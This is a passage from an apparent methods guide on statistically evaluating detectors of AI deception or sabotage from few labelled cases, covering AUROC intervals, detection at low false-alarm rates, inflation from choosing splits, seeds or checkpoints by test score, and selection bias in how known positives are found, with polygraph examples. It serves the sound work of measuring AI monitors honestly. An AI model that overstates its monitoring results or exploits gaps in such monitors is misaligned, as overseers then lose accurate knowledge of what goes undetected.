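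The logit interval also performs better in simulations. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, found that the untransformed interval had only 89% coverage for 40 cases and a true AUROC of 0.9, while the logit interval had coverage of 95% or slightly above in balanced samples. With nine negatives per positive, the logit interval's coverage fell slightly below 95%. The headline split has a hundred negatives per positive, so the interval of 0.72 to 0.99 may be a little too narrow. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) reports accurate logit intervals for totals as small as 63 cases, using a variance calculated from the scores.

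The evidence is less reassuring when positives are very few. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, simulated credit scores for 5 to 50 borrowers who defaulted and 250 who did not. Coverage was poor with 15 or fewer defaulters, and bootstrap intervals were too narrow below about 20. The normal interval did better than the bootstrap and worked reasonably well with ten. However, the true AUROC was 0.72, and skew matters less there than it does closer to 1, such as at 0.95.

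Kottas and colleagues also offer a shortcut that computes a confidence interval from only the AUROC and the total sample size, but it is unreliable here. It assumes classes of equal size, and its coverage fell to about 76% with nine negatives per positive. For the headline split's 1,010 cases, it would give an interval of 0.93 to 0.97, which is too narrow because the shortcut counts each negative as being as informative as a positive.

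If all ten positives outscore every negative, the AUROC is 1 and the logit interval is undefined. A cautious substitute is the Wilson interval for ten detections out of ten, which has a lower limit of 0.72.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless detector

If a company runs a detector on 100,000 conversations a day and its reviewers can read 100 flags a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.1%. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, so the range the company can use has almost no effect on it.

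Two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.95 can therefore catch very different numbers of positives at a low false-alarm rate. One might score nine of ten positives above every negative and the tenth above half of them, so it catches nine without a false alarm. The other might score each positive above 950 of the 1,000 negatives, so it catches none until it has raised 50 false alarms. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch no positives at a 1% false-alarm rate. In a real example from the first section, Gao's monitor ranked pairs well but caught none of 38 positives at its threshold.

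Privacy researchers met this problem in membership inference attacks, which predict whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined a simple attack that flags examples on which the model makes small errors. The attack was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members, but caught 0% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%.

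They propose that papers plot the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and optionally report the detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as that from 10% to 100%. McNeil and Hanley (1984) had already shown how to calculate confidence limits for the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Reporting this rate is now conventional in work on these attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUROC as supplementary and adds a partial area under the curve, which covers only low false-alarm rates.

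The proposal also suits detectors of deception or sabotage, and 0.1%, 1% and 5% are sensible false-alarm rates to report. The horizontal axis should still be logarithmic, but a logarithmic vertical axis is less useful for these detectors. A privacy attack succeeds if it confidently exposes a few people, so the difference between identifying 0.1% and 1% of members matters. A detector's operators usually care about the difference between 60% and 90%, which a logarithmic axis squeezes together. And with ten positives, the lowest detection rate above zero is 10%.

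### Two uncertainties in "detection at 1% false alarms"

Carlini and colleagues used 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members in their example. A team that adopts their figure with ten positives and 1,000 negatives faces two uncertainties, which papers often leave out.

Suppose the team sets its threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest negative scores, so that it flags exactly ten of the 1,000 negatives. Eight of the ten positives score above the threshold, and the team reports "80% detection at 1% false alarms". The 80% is uncertain because there are only ten positives, and its Wilson interval is 49% to 94%.

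The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives and would change with another 1,000 negatives from the same source. The exact interval for 10 flags among 1,000 negatives is 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true rate at this threshold could be half or nearly twice the stated one. For a claimed rate of 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the highest-scoring negative, and the interval is 0.003% to 0.56%.

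This affects the detection rate wherever the ROC curve is steep. The team can check by counting the positives caught at the thresholds that flag 5 and 18 of its negatives. If those thresholds catch six and nine positives, the estimated detection rate at a true false-alarm rate of 1% could plausibly lie anywhere from 60% to 90%, before accounting for the uncertainty from having only ten positives.

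A report is clearer if it gives results at a stated threshold instead of at a target false-alarm rate. For example, at a threshold of 0.86, the detector caught 8 of 10 positives (49%–94%) and flagged 10 of 1,000 negatives (0.5%–1.8%). The two kinds of claim lead to different intervals. In a medical example from *pROC*, a paper on software for ROC curves, the interval for the detection rate was 26% to 54% at one threshold, but 33% to 69% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

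The interval for the false-alarm rate is strictly valid only if the team set the threshold using other data. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes a compromise for laboratories without a second data set. Its researchers considered only thresholds a whole number of standard deviations above the mean for negative samples, which left them little room to tune the threshold to the results.

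### The smallest false-alarm rate a test can measure

The smallest false-alarm rate above zero that a test can measure is one divided by the number of negatives. With 1,000 negatives, the measured rate changes in steps of 0.1%, so the test cannot distinguish a true rate of 0.01% from one of 0.05%. An ROC curve with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic axis has no points below the smallest measurable rate.

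Supporting a claim that the false-alarm rate is below a given level takes more negatives than measuring a step of that size. As with clean red-team results, a detector that raises no false alarms needs 299 negatives to support a rate below 1% and 2,995 to support one below 0.1%. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues put the requirement for 0.01% at 29,956, but the largest test set behind the intervals in their main text had 9,251 negatives, so none of those tests could have supported 0.01% even with no false alarms. The team's 1,000 negatives could support a claim that the rate is below 1%, but not below 0.1%.

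### The LaRA bootstrap

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measured both uncertainties together. Their detector looks for contamination, meaning test problems that appeared in a language model's training data. For each of three models, they used 30 mathematics problems from its training data as positives and 30 from a 2026 competition as negatives.

For one of the models, Eurus, they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, each with 30 positives and 30 negatives. They reset the threshold for 5% false alarms in every sample, so the intervals include the threshold's uncertainty. The widest interval was for their method combined with an earlier one called Self-Critique, with a detection rate of 23% and an interval from 0% to 92%. The paper's main results give 38% for the same combination at the same stage of training, which is also within that interval.

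With 30 negatives, each false alarm adds 3.3 percentage points, so a 5% limit allows only one. The highest-scoring negative is missing from about 36% of bootstrap samples, and the threshold then drops. If many positives score just below that negative, the detection rate jumps.

Gwak and colleagues conclude that readers should not treat small differences in detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate as statistically meaningful. This advice is sound, and it also applies to large differences. In their introduction, they report that the method achieves up to 3.5 times the detection rate of the best earlier method. That ratio matches the results for another model, 46% against 13%, for which they ran no bootstrap.

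They also say that their main conclusions from AUROC still hold, but the intervals only weakly support this. Self-Critique's AUROC on Eurus late in training was 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.85. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives nearly the same range, 0.57 to 0.84. Since the methods scored the same 60 problems, their errors may be related, and separate intervals cannot show which method is better. A direct comparison would resample the problems, keeping each problem's scores from both methods together, and calculate an interval for the difference in AUROC.

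## How choosing the best train-test split inflates the result

The intervals in the earlier sections assume that the team would have reported its test result however it turned out. In the worked example, the team instead split its 30 positives at random several times, trained and tested a detector on each split, and reported the one that caught nine out of ten. Each test was valid on its own, because no case was in both the training set and the test set, so the inflation comes entirely from choosing among them.

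### How often a random split looks this good

As before, the detector catches 21 of the 30 positives whatever the split. There are 30,045,015 ways to pick ten positives from 30. A test part with exactly nine catches combines nine of the 21 catches with one of the nine misses, so its probability is

$$\frac{\binom{21}{9}\binom{9}{1}}{\binom{30}{10}}=\frac{2{,}645{,}370}{30{,}045{,}015}=8.8\%.$$

The same calculation gives a 1.2% chance of ten catches. A random split therefore shows a detection rate of 90% or more about 10% of the time, although the detector catches only 70% of these positives. If the team draws *k* splits independently, the chance that at least one shows a rate of 90% or more is 1 − 0.9^*k*.

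| Splits tried | Chance of nine or more catches in the best split | Chance of ten | Average catches in the best split | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 7.0 | 92% |
| 7 | 52% | 8% | 8.5 | 85% |
| 20 | 88% | 21% | 9.1 | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 9.7 | 37% |

The last column shows coverage, which describes repeated samples, so its set-up is slightly different. Suppose the true detection rate is 70%, and each time a team draws 30 new positives, tries *k* splits and calculates a Wilson interval from the best one. The interval contains the true rate 92% of the time when the team tries one split, but only 37% of the time when it uses the best of 100. The Wilson calculation doesn't account for the number of splits tried, so nine detections out of ten give the same interval after one split as after 100.

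Choosing the split put more of the positives that the detector catches into the test part and left fewer among the other 20, without improving the detector.

A researcher can choose the best split in good faith, for example by rerunning a script after fixing a bug, getting a different split by accident, and keeping the run that seemed to work.

### Trying several seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Depending on the code, changing the seed redraws the split, changes the random choices made during training, or does both. If the split stays fixed, each seed produces a slightly different detector, and the team tests all of them on the same positives.

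The worked example assumes that training never changes a verdict, so seeds would have no effect on a fixed split. Suppose instead that a detector always catches five of ten test positives, always misses one, and catches each of the other four half the time, depending on the seed. It catches seven on average. With one seed in 16, it catches all four borderline cases, for a total of nine, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten seeds is 48%. No seed will let it catch all ten, but a new split could replace the positive it always misses with an easier one.

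Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured such effects on 2,047 public tabular data sets with a median of about 1,900 rows. For each data set, he compared a sound evaluation with one that broke a single rule. Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of their average raised AUROC by 0.045 on average and increased it in 92% of the data sets.

A second experiment in the same study gives a much smaller figure. Roth varied the number of seeds from 5 to 100, using two learning methods. For random forests, which combine many randomly grown decision trees, the best score with ten seeds was 0.016 above the average. For logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, the difference was exactly zero at every number of seeds.

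That zero helps explain the disagreement. In this study, logistic regression produces the same model every time it trains on the same data, so its score could change only if the split did. The second experiment must therefore have kept the splits fixed and varied only the randomness in training. No average of 0 and 0.016 can equal 0.045, so the first experiment must have differed in some other way, probably because its seeds also changed the splits. Roth notes that the other experiments use seed 42 for both splits and training, while the two seed experiments use seeds counting up from 0. He does not say whether those seeds change the splits, and he has not released the raw results, so this explanation remains an inference.

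The larger figure, 0.045, does not fit the curve from the second experiment, which rises with the logarithm of the number of seeds and would reach that value only after about 5,900 seeds. *Which leakage types actually matter?* (Roth, 2026), a web page about the study, nevertheless combines the curve with the larger figure and gives an inflation of 0.08 for 100 seeds, where the paper's own table has 0.026. It is safest to use 0.016 for retraining a random forest on fixed splits, and to treat 0.045 as a possible inflation when something besides the training also varies.

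The effect is larger in small data sets. When Roth cut tables down to 50 rows, picking the best of ten seeds raised the result by 0.137, compared with 0.059 at 2,000 rows. At 5,000 rows the gain was only 0.007, and he concludes that the effect has practically vanished by then. But if the noise shrank with the square root of the sample size, the gain would have fallen only to about 0.037, and the 5,000-row figures come from a different group of data sets, so the drop may not be due to size alone. Someone with 30 positives is at the small end of this range.

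### Choosing the configuration or checkpoint by test score

Teams also choose among settings, such as the learning method or the network layer that a monitor reads. If they choose by test score, the chosen setting's score is again the highest of several noisy ones. In Roth's study, picking the best of five configurations this way raised AUROC by 0.022 over a configuration picked at random, and picking the best of ten raised it by 0.040.

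Part of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. Roth attributes about 90% of it to noise at typical sizes, but he estimates the noise from the same kind of seed experiment that produced the 0.045. With 0.016 instead, the share due to noise would be closer to 40%.

Teams often save several copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. This is harmless if they judge the checkpoints on cases outside the test part. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined what happens when teams use the test part instead. They audited intrusion detectors that look for attacks in records of how a computer's processes, files and network connections interact. Attacks are very rare in these records. On one host, a standard list labels 46 of some 357,000 scored items as part of an attack.

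Moon and colleagues kept the trained models and changed only the rule for picking a checkpoint. Their measure is the share of attack campaigns that a detector finds, averaged over all levels of precision. In 26 of 30 configurations, the final checkpoint scored lower than the one with the best test score. The median drop was 0.032.

The drop was far larger in the four configurations they studied most closely, each with 40 trained models and seven checkpoints per model. The detector Orthrus fell from 0.53 to 0.28 on one host, and another detector, Velox, fell from 0.76 to 0.42 on a second.

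Most of the gap came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to suit each model on those particular test cases, rather than from models getting worse late in training. To check this, Moon and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by how well the other 39 models did at that stage. The resulting averages were within 0.04 of those for the final checkpoint. The better detector on each host was the same under every selection rule, so the audit casts doubt on how well the winning detector did, but not on which one won. The audit does not measure performance on new hosts.

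Roth found a smaller effect, an average gain of 0.008 AUROC, when he used test data to decide when to stop training. The two measures are on different scales, but the scarcity of attacks probably explains some of the difference, because reaching one more campaign can change a score substantially.

### Designing a split so that its parts resemble each other

A team can also choose a split without looking at any score. Stratified splitting, for example, keeps the share of positives the same in the training and test sets. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) recommends it because a purely random split can leave a rare class out of the test set.

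In *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train–Test Splitting Methods*, Tan and Grellois (2026) start with a stratified split and swap cases of the same class between the training and test sets, keeping a swap only if it makes the two sets more alike. Across 15 data sets, the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.874 with these splits and 0.860 with random ones.

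The swaps don't use the test scores, so this is not selection on the result. It can even make a lucky split less likely. Suppose the catches from the five sources number 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1, as in the earlier example, and the team always puts two positives from each source into the test part. Nine catches would then occur in 4% of splits instead of 9%, and ten would be impossible.

Still, a higher score does not show that the estimate is more accurate. Tan and Grellois had no independent measure of the models' true performance, and a test part made to resemble the training part may be easier than the cases the detector is used on. Their results also show how much a team could raise its score by trying several splitting methods and reporting the best result, which amounts to choosing the split by test score. On records of 299 heart-failure patients, the F1 score was 0.76 with random splitting,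 0.81 with their method and 0.91 with a third method.

### Could the best of many useless detectors have done as well?

One way to judge a selected result is to compare it with the best result that luck alone would produce from the same number of attempts. *Beware the Null Hypothesis* (Forman and Cohen, 2005) gives tables of the score that the best of many classifiers must exceed, on a test set of a given size, to rule out that all of them are guessing. The tables cover accuracy, F1, AUROC and the number of true positives among the ten highest scores. Forman and Cohen warn that the danger is greatest when the test set has few positives or few negatives, however large the training set is.

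With ten positives and 1,000 negatives, a detector that assigns random scores has a 5% chance of an AUROC above about 0.65. The best of 20 such detectors has a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.75, and the best of 100 has the same chance of exceeding about 0.79. With 100 positives instead of ten, the threshold for the best of 20 falls to about 0.58.

For accuracy, there is an exact formula. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one random classifier gets at most *x* answers right, the best of *k* independent ones gets at most *x* right with probability *F*(*x*)^*k*. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) uses this to calculate the expected accuracy of the best of *k* random classifiers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, one random classifier averages 50%, but the best of ten averages 57.5%.

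They applied the formula to language models that had to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. For each model and task, they tried up to 200 sets of examples and kept the best score. Of these best scores, 255 beat ordinary guessing, but 56 of those did not beat the best score from as many guessers as there were sets of examples.

Such a test is easy to pass. An AUROC of 0.95 from ten positives passes even after 100 attempts, so the detector is almost certainly better than chance, but its true AUROC may still be much lower than 0.95.

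### Keeping each source whole

The split also determines which new cases the result applies to. A random split of the 30 positives will put lies from most of the source models in both the training and test sets. The test lies may then share phrasing or subject with training lies from the same model, so the detector can catch them by recognising the source. This test is too easy if the detector will later be used on deception from models with no labelled examples.

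The documentation of bioLeak, a software package for checking biomedical models, lists repeated measurements from one patient on both sides of a split as a form of data leakage. Likewise, for a detector, all positives from one source belong on the same side. Negatives from that source belong there too, because the detector could otherwise learn to recognise the source from them.

How much this changes the score depends on how alike the related cases are. Roth could test it on only one data set, a record of clicks on advertisements, where putting clicks on the same advertisement in both the training and test sets raised AUROC by about 0.01. He expects a larger increase for medical records with several entries per patient, but most public data sets no longer contain the identifiers that show which cases are related.

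Holding out whole sources leaves more room for selection, however. With five sources, there are only ten ways to hold out two. Suppose each source has six positive cases and the detector catches 6, 6, 5, 3 and 1 of them. Across the ten splits, the result then ranges from 4 out of 12 to 12 out of 12. A team that tried every split could report a perfect score for a detector that misses five of the six cases from one source.

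### Remedies, in order of preference

The best protection is to set aside some positives and not use them until the detector, its threshold and every other setting are final. Raschka stresses that a test set should be used only once. An interval computed from the reserved positives needs no adjustment, even if the team tried a thousand seeds beforehand, because none of those attempts could use them. Reserving them also protects against choices that nobody recorded or remembers.

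Holding out an untouched test set leaves few positives for either testing or development. If ten of the 30 are set aside and the detector catches seven of them, the confidence interval for its recall runs from 40% to 89%, and only 20 positives remain for development. Raschka advises against relying on a single held-out part when data are scarce. A team that has already looked at all 30 positives can't get an untouched set by drawing a new split. It has to freeze the detector and then collect new positives, ideally from new sources.

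If that isn't possible, the team should use cross-validation, which scores every positive once while it is held out. The team divides the positives into groups, called folds, and tests each fold with a detector trained on everything else. With one fold per source, the worked example needs five detectors, each trained on 24 positives and tested on six. The pooled result is 21 out of 30, with a Wilson interval of 52% to 83%, or wider once the team allows for positives that share a source. The team can't leave out difficult positives, so it has very little room to choose a favorable split.

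Scores from separately trained detectors may lie on different scales, so each fold needs its own threshold, set on negatives outside that fold. The 70% was measured on detectors trained on 24 positives, but the team will probably deploy one trained on all 30, which has not been tested.

The interval also has to come from the pooled count. Many papers calculate it from the spread of the fold scores, as if the folds were independent, although the detectors share most of their training data. Roth tested such intervals against large held-out samples, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the held-out score only 55% of the time.

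The third choice is to report the full distribution over splits. In the example, the team would say that it drew 100 random splits, that the average was seven catches out of ten, and that 97% of splits can be expected to give between five and nine. Readers could then see that the headline figure of nine is at the top of that range. The range shows how the same 21 catches and nine misses fall into different test parts. It is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't show how another 30 positives would have turned out.

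Nested selection keeps the held-out source from influencing the choice of settings. The team holds out one source as before, then runs a second round of cross-validation on the remaining four. It uses that inner round to pick the checkpoint, layer and other settings, retrains with them on all four sources, and then scores the held-out source. Repeating this for each source gives one result per positive. Raschka recommends nested cross-validation for comparing learning methods on small data sets.

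With five sources, nested cross-validation trains each candidate setting 20 times, and the best setting may differ from one held-out source to the next. The result describes the whole procedure, including how it picks settings. A team that tunes anything needs nested cross-validation in addition to scoring each positive once, because running ordinary cross-validation for many settings and reporting the best score gives an inflated result.

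The last resort is to correct for the number of attempts. If the team tried 20 splits, it can divide the 5% error rate of a one-sided lower bound by 20. The bound *L* for nine out of ten then solves

$$10L^9(1-L)+L^{10}=\frac{0.05}{20}=0.0025,$$

which gives 0.42 instead of 0.61. The reasoning is that each split's bound exceeds the true rate at most 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of the 20 does is at most 5%. This holds even though the splits overlap.

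A corrected lower bound of 42% is lower than the 53% that the team gets by scoring all 30 positives once, so the correction loses information. It also does not replace the misleading 90%, and it is valid only if the team counted every attempt, including abandoned ones. After 100 splits, even a score of ten out of ten would give a corrected lower bound of only 47%.

### What repeated splits can and cannot add

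Averaging the results of all 100 splits avoids the inflation that comes from choosing the best one, but it still uses only the original 30 positives. In the worked example, the average approaches seven out of ten as the number of splits grows, which the team could have calculated from 21 out of 30.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, use a formula that shows where the limit lies. If one split's result has variance σ², and the results of two splits have covariance τ because they reuse the same cases, the average of *k* splits has variance

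$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\tau.$$

The first term disappears as *k* grows, and the second approaches τ. With independent positives and a true rate of 70%, σ² is 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021, and τ is 0.7 × 0.3/30 = 0.007. The standard deviation is 14.5 percentage points for one split, 9.9 for the average of five splits, and 8.8 for the average of 20. More splits can't reduce it below 8.4 points, the standard deviation from scoring 30 positives once. If the positives share sources with a correlation of 0.5, that minimum rises to about 15.6 points.

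Eve and colleagues nevertheless found that repeated splits can help more than this suggests. They define the sample gain as how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise result. In the worked example, one split tests a third of the positives, so the gain can never exceed three. The same reasoning would limit the gain to five in their simulations, where each split tested a fifth of the cases. After 200 splits, two stable learning methods reached about five, but a small neural network reached 10 and a method based on random features reached 15. On real medical images and text, some gains were as high as about 11 after only 20 splits.

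The additional gain comes from borderline cases. When a verdict depends on which cases the detector trained on, one split records only a catch or a miss, while many splits show how often detectors of this kind catch that case. The approximate gain is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\omega},$$

where ω, which Eve and colleagues call the redundancy, is the share of cases in each test part multiplied by the correlation between two detectors' errors on the same case. If training never changes a verdict, the correlation is 1 and the limit of three returns. If the correlation were 0.5, the limit would be six.

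A team can estimate the redundancy after three to five splits and stop early if it is high. This estimate is reliable only with more than roughly 20 labelled cases, and gains were smaller in the simulations with the fewest labels. The added precision applies to the average performance of detectors produced by the training procedure, but the team will deploy one particular detector.

Retraining with new seeds on a fixed split reduces the error less than drawing new splits does. It averages out the randomness of training, but if the ten test positives happen to be easy, they are easy for every seed. Only new splits reduce that error, and they cannot bring it below the floor without new positives.

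### Spotting selection when nobody reports the number of attempts

Most papers give no count of the splits, seeds or checkpoints behind a result. A reader can still look for several signs.

Choosing the threshold, the checkpoint and the other settings requires data, but a paper may report no separate set of cases for this. If it accounts for all 30 positives as 20 for training and 10 for testing, and mentions no inner cross-validation, those settings were chosen on either the training cases or the test cases.

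Another sign is a best result reported without the other results. Moon and colleagues ask authors to report how many models they trained, along with the mean, an interval, the minimum and the maximum of the results, and do not accept the best of several results alone. An odd division of the data or an unusual seed is a weaker sign, because there may be a harmless reason for it.

Released code is more reliable than the description in a paper. Moon and colleagues read the code of nine intrusion detectors and found that four used test labels. Orthrus and Velox used them to pick checkpoints, ThreaTrace to decide which models to accept, and MAGIC to set its threshold. The MAGIC paper describes a threshold based on false alarms among harmless activity, so a reader without the code would not have known that the detector used test labels.

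Readers can sometimes spot a favourable split from the reported results. If a paper reports that its detector found nine of the 10 positives in the main test, and elsewhere reports 21 of all 30, the detector found only 12 of the 20 positives outside the test part. A random split would produce a gap at least this large in the test part's favour 10% of the time, so the gap is a reason to ask how the split was chosen but is far from proof that it was chosen for its result.

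When there is no second figure to compare, the reader can ask how few splits someone would need to try for the result to be unsurprising. If a true rate near 70% seems plausible, seven splits are enough for an even chance that at least one gives nine or more catches, and 59 are enough for an even chance of ten. Trying seven splits can easily be done in an afternoon, so nine out of ten, with no account of how the split was chosen, is weak evidence against 70%. Roth suggests that reviewers ask how many seeds the authors tried and whether they touched the test set before the final report. If no answer is available, Moon and colleagues would record independent selection as "not established", which leaves open whether the authors selected on the test set.

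## Correcting for how the known positives were found

Scoring every positive once removes the variation caused by how the data were split, but the set of positives may already favour the detector. Positives become known when a user complains, a reviewer happens to read the transcript, or a detector flags the case. If the cases a detector catches are found more often than the ones it misses, the known positives overstate its detection rate. This can happen even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. The next section covers evasion, which is a separate problem.

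### When the detector found every known positive

Suppose a company runs a detector on live conversations. Its reviewers read only the flagged conversations and record each confirmed case as a known positive. If a team later tests the same detector on those cases, it will measure a detection rate of 100% whether the true rate is 95% or 5%, because positives the detector missed were never recorded. Collecting more cases in the same way would make the result more misleading, because the confidence interval would narrow around 100%.

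Medical researchers call this kind of problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects which patients get the follow-up examination that determines whether they are ill.

### The selection ratio

Usually some missed positives do come to light, only less often than caught ones. The selection ratio, *s*, is how many times likelier a caught positive is to become known than a missed one. Write *D* for the true detection rate, *u* for the probability that a caught positive becomes known and *w* for the same probability for a missed one, so that *s* = *u*/*w*. Among all positives, a share *Du* is both caught and known, and a share (1 − *D*)*w* is missed and known. The measured rate *M* uses only the known ones, so its odds are

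$$\frac{M}{1-M}=\frac{Du}{(1-D)w}=s\times\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

Dividing by *s* gives the correction:

$$\frac{D}{1-D}=\frac{1}{s}\times\frac{M}{1-M}.$$

The true odds of detection equal the measured odds divided by the selection ratio, *s*. To apply this correction, the team counts each known miss *s* times. If the detector caught 9 of 10 known positives and *s* is 3, the one miss counts as three, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 75% (9 of 12). If *s* is 10, the miss counts as ten, and the rate falls to 47% (9 of 19).

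| Selection ratio | 9 of 10 caught | 21 of 30 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 90% (60%–98%) | 70% (52%–83%) |
| 3 | 75% (33%–95%) | 44% (27%–63%) |
| 10 | 47% (13%–85%) | 19% (10%–33%) |

Each interval is a Wilson interval with the same correction applied to both ends. This calculation assumes that the ratio is known and the positives are independent. If the 30 positives share sources with a correlation of 0.5, the interval at a ratio of 3 widens to 17%–75%. The correction also does not remove the effect of the lucky split from the first column.

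The ratio can be below 1. If a company's detector blocks the conversations it flags, the positives that become incidents are mostly ones it missed. With a ratio of one half, detecting 21 of 30 known positives would correspond to a true detection rate of 82%.

### The ratio at which a conclusion fails

A team rarely knows its selection ratio, but it can report how large the ratio would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This threshold is the measured odds divided by the odds the conclusion requires. For example, the claim that a detector catches at least half of all positives requires odds of 1. If the detector caught 21 of 30 known positives, the measured odds are 21 to 9, or about 2.3, so the claim fails if caught positives are more than about 2.3 times as likely as missed ones to become known. If it caught 9 of 10, the claim fails if the ratio exceeds 9.

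Those figures ignore sampling error. If we start from the lower end of each Wilson interval instead, the claim fails at 1.1 for 21 of 30 and at 1.5 for 9 of 10, so almost any selection is enough to make it fail.

Selection mainly weakens claims about what the detector misses, and other conclusions are much less sensitive to it. For example, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, a flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by at least five as long as the detection rate is 10% or more. If the detector flagged 21 of 30 known positives, the corrected detection rate stays at or above 10% for selection ratios up to 21, so the conclusion still holds if the false-alarm rate is right.

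### Evidence that could bound the ratio

A team can make a first estimate of how many times more likely a flagged positive is to become known than a missed one by looking at how it reviews cases. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and a random 2% of the others, and positives come to light no other way, this ratio is 50. If user complaints also expose a tenth of positives, whether flagged or not, a missed positive has a 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% chance of becoming known, and the ratio falls to about 8.5.

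Recording how each case was found, as recommended earlier, allows a second check. Suppose an earlier version of the detector found 18 of the 30 positives, and the other 12 came from complaints or random reading. If the current detector catches 15 of the 18 but only six of the 12, the rate to report is the one for the 12, which is 50%, with an interval from 25% to 75%.

Even complaints from users who never see the detector's output can inflate its measured catch rate, because blatant lies are easier for both people and software to notice. Suppose there are 1,000 blatant lies and 1,000 subtle ones, and the detector catches 900 of the blatant lies and 300 of the subtle ones, a true rate of 60%. If users report 300 blatant lies and 50 subtle ones, the detector would catch about 270 and 15 of those, or 81% of the reported cases. The selection ratio is 2.9, meaning that lies the detector catches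 are 2.9 times as likely to be reported as lies it misses. The ratio would be 1 only if the cases came from a random sample or from a search that finds subtle and blatant lies equally well.

### Lie detectors and confessed liars

The polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's sweating, blood pressure and breathing during questioning. To measure its accuracy on real suspects, researchers need to know who lied, and they have usually relied on confessions. But police use failed tests to obtain confessions.

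*Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) describes how confessions determine which polygraph cases enter a study when there are several suspects. Examiners test the suspects one at a time until someone fails, and then interrogate that person. If the person confesses, the case can enter a study. If an innocent suspect fails but does not confess, or a guilty one passes and so is not interrogated, the error never enters the data, which leaves only cases in which the original examiner was right.

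Researchers then ask a second examiner to score the charts without knowing the facts of the case. Scoring is highly consistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between the original and blind scores in one set of 267 charts, so the second examiner mostly reproduces the original verdicts. This is not an independent check, because the selection had already guaranteed that those verdicts were correct.

A 1989 study by Murray came close to the limiting case. According to Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, examiners judged 239 of 552 criminal suspects deceptive and pressed them to confess, and 104 did. They did not press the 313 who passed, and none of those confessed. Other people's confessions cleared three suspects who had failed and 18 who had passed. Murray counted only the three as errors and reported an accuracy of 99.4%, a figure that assumes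 the other 132 who failed were guilty and the other 295 who passed were innocent. Ruscio points out that a coin toss might have scored just as high. Half the suspects would have "failed", many of them would have confessed under pressure, and hardly any errors would have come to light.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a milder example with numbers. In it, 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test, and 30% of those who fail confess, compared with 10% of those who pass. A study of the suspects who confessed would include 60 who failed and 10 who passed, giving a detection rate of 86% when the true rate is 67%. Dividing the measured odds of 6 by the selection ratio of 3 gives the true odds of 2. If the true rate were 80%, the same selection ratio would give a measured rate of 92%.

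Only seven field studies of lie detection, with 582 tests in total, met the National Research Council's minimal criteria. Their median AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory data. The Council concluded that these results most likely overstate accuracy in real investigations, partly because of selection. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed later research and found that its quality had changed little and that the Council's conclusions still stood.

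Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, used files from a large US government programme to compare guilty suspects who confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators caught by other means. They found no difference in scores or decisions that they could attribute to the confessions, and argue that critics overstate the problem when they treat every study that selects cases by confession as contaminated. This is the right kind of comparison for bounding a selection ratio, but it covers only guilty people whom investigators eventually caught. If passing the test made investigators lose interest in a suspect, both groups would be missing guilty people who passed and were never caught.

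Collecting confessions that do not depend on the test is difficult. Iacono describes an attempt in which researchers took Canadian police cases where nobody had confessed after the test and looked for confessions that later police work had produced. The polygraph was right for only 57% of the suspects whom these confessions cleared. The researchers could not calculate a rate for guilty suspects, because police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed the test. A company that closes its inquiry after a flag, or never opens one without a flag, will have the same gap in its records.

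### ROC curves from selected cases

The selection effects described so far raise the measured rate. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2017) shows that selection can either raise or lower the measured AUROC. Cook considers organisations such as tax authorities, which audit the returns that a model has already flagged as suspicious and so learn the truth only about those.

Cook demonstrates this with expert ratings of white wines. A classifier trained to predict which wines the experts would rate as good had an AUROC of 0.83 on 1,665 test wines. Cook then supposed that the experts had time to taste only the half that the classifier ranked highest. On that half, the same classifier's AUROC was 0.60, because the test no longer included the clearly bad wines, which it could easily tell from the clearly good ones.

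At a fixed threshold, the same selection raises the detection rate. Removing low-scoring cases removes misses, so a larger share of the remaining positives lies above the threshold. It also removes negatives that the classifier correctly left unflagged, so the false-alarm rate rises too. A paper could therefore overstate the detection rate while understating the AUROC.

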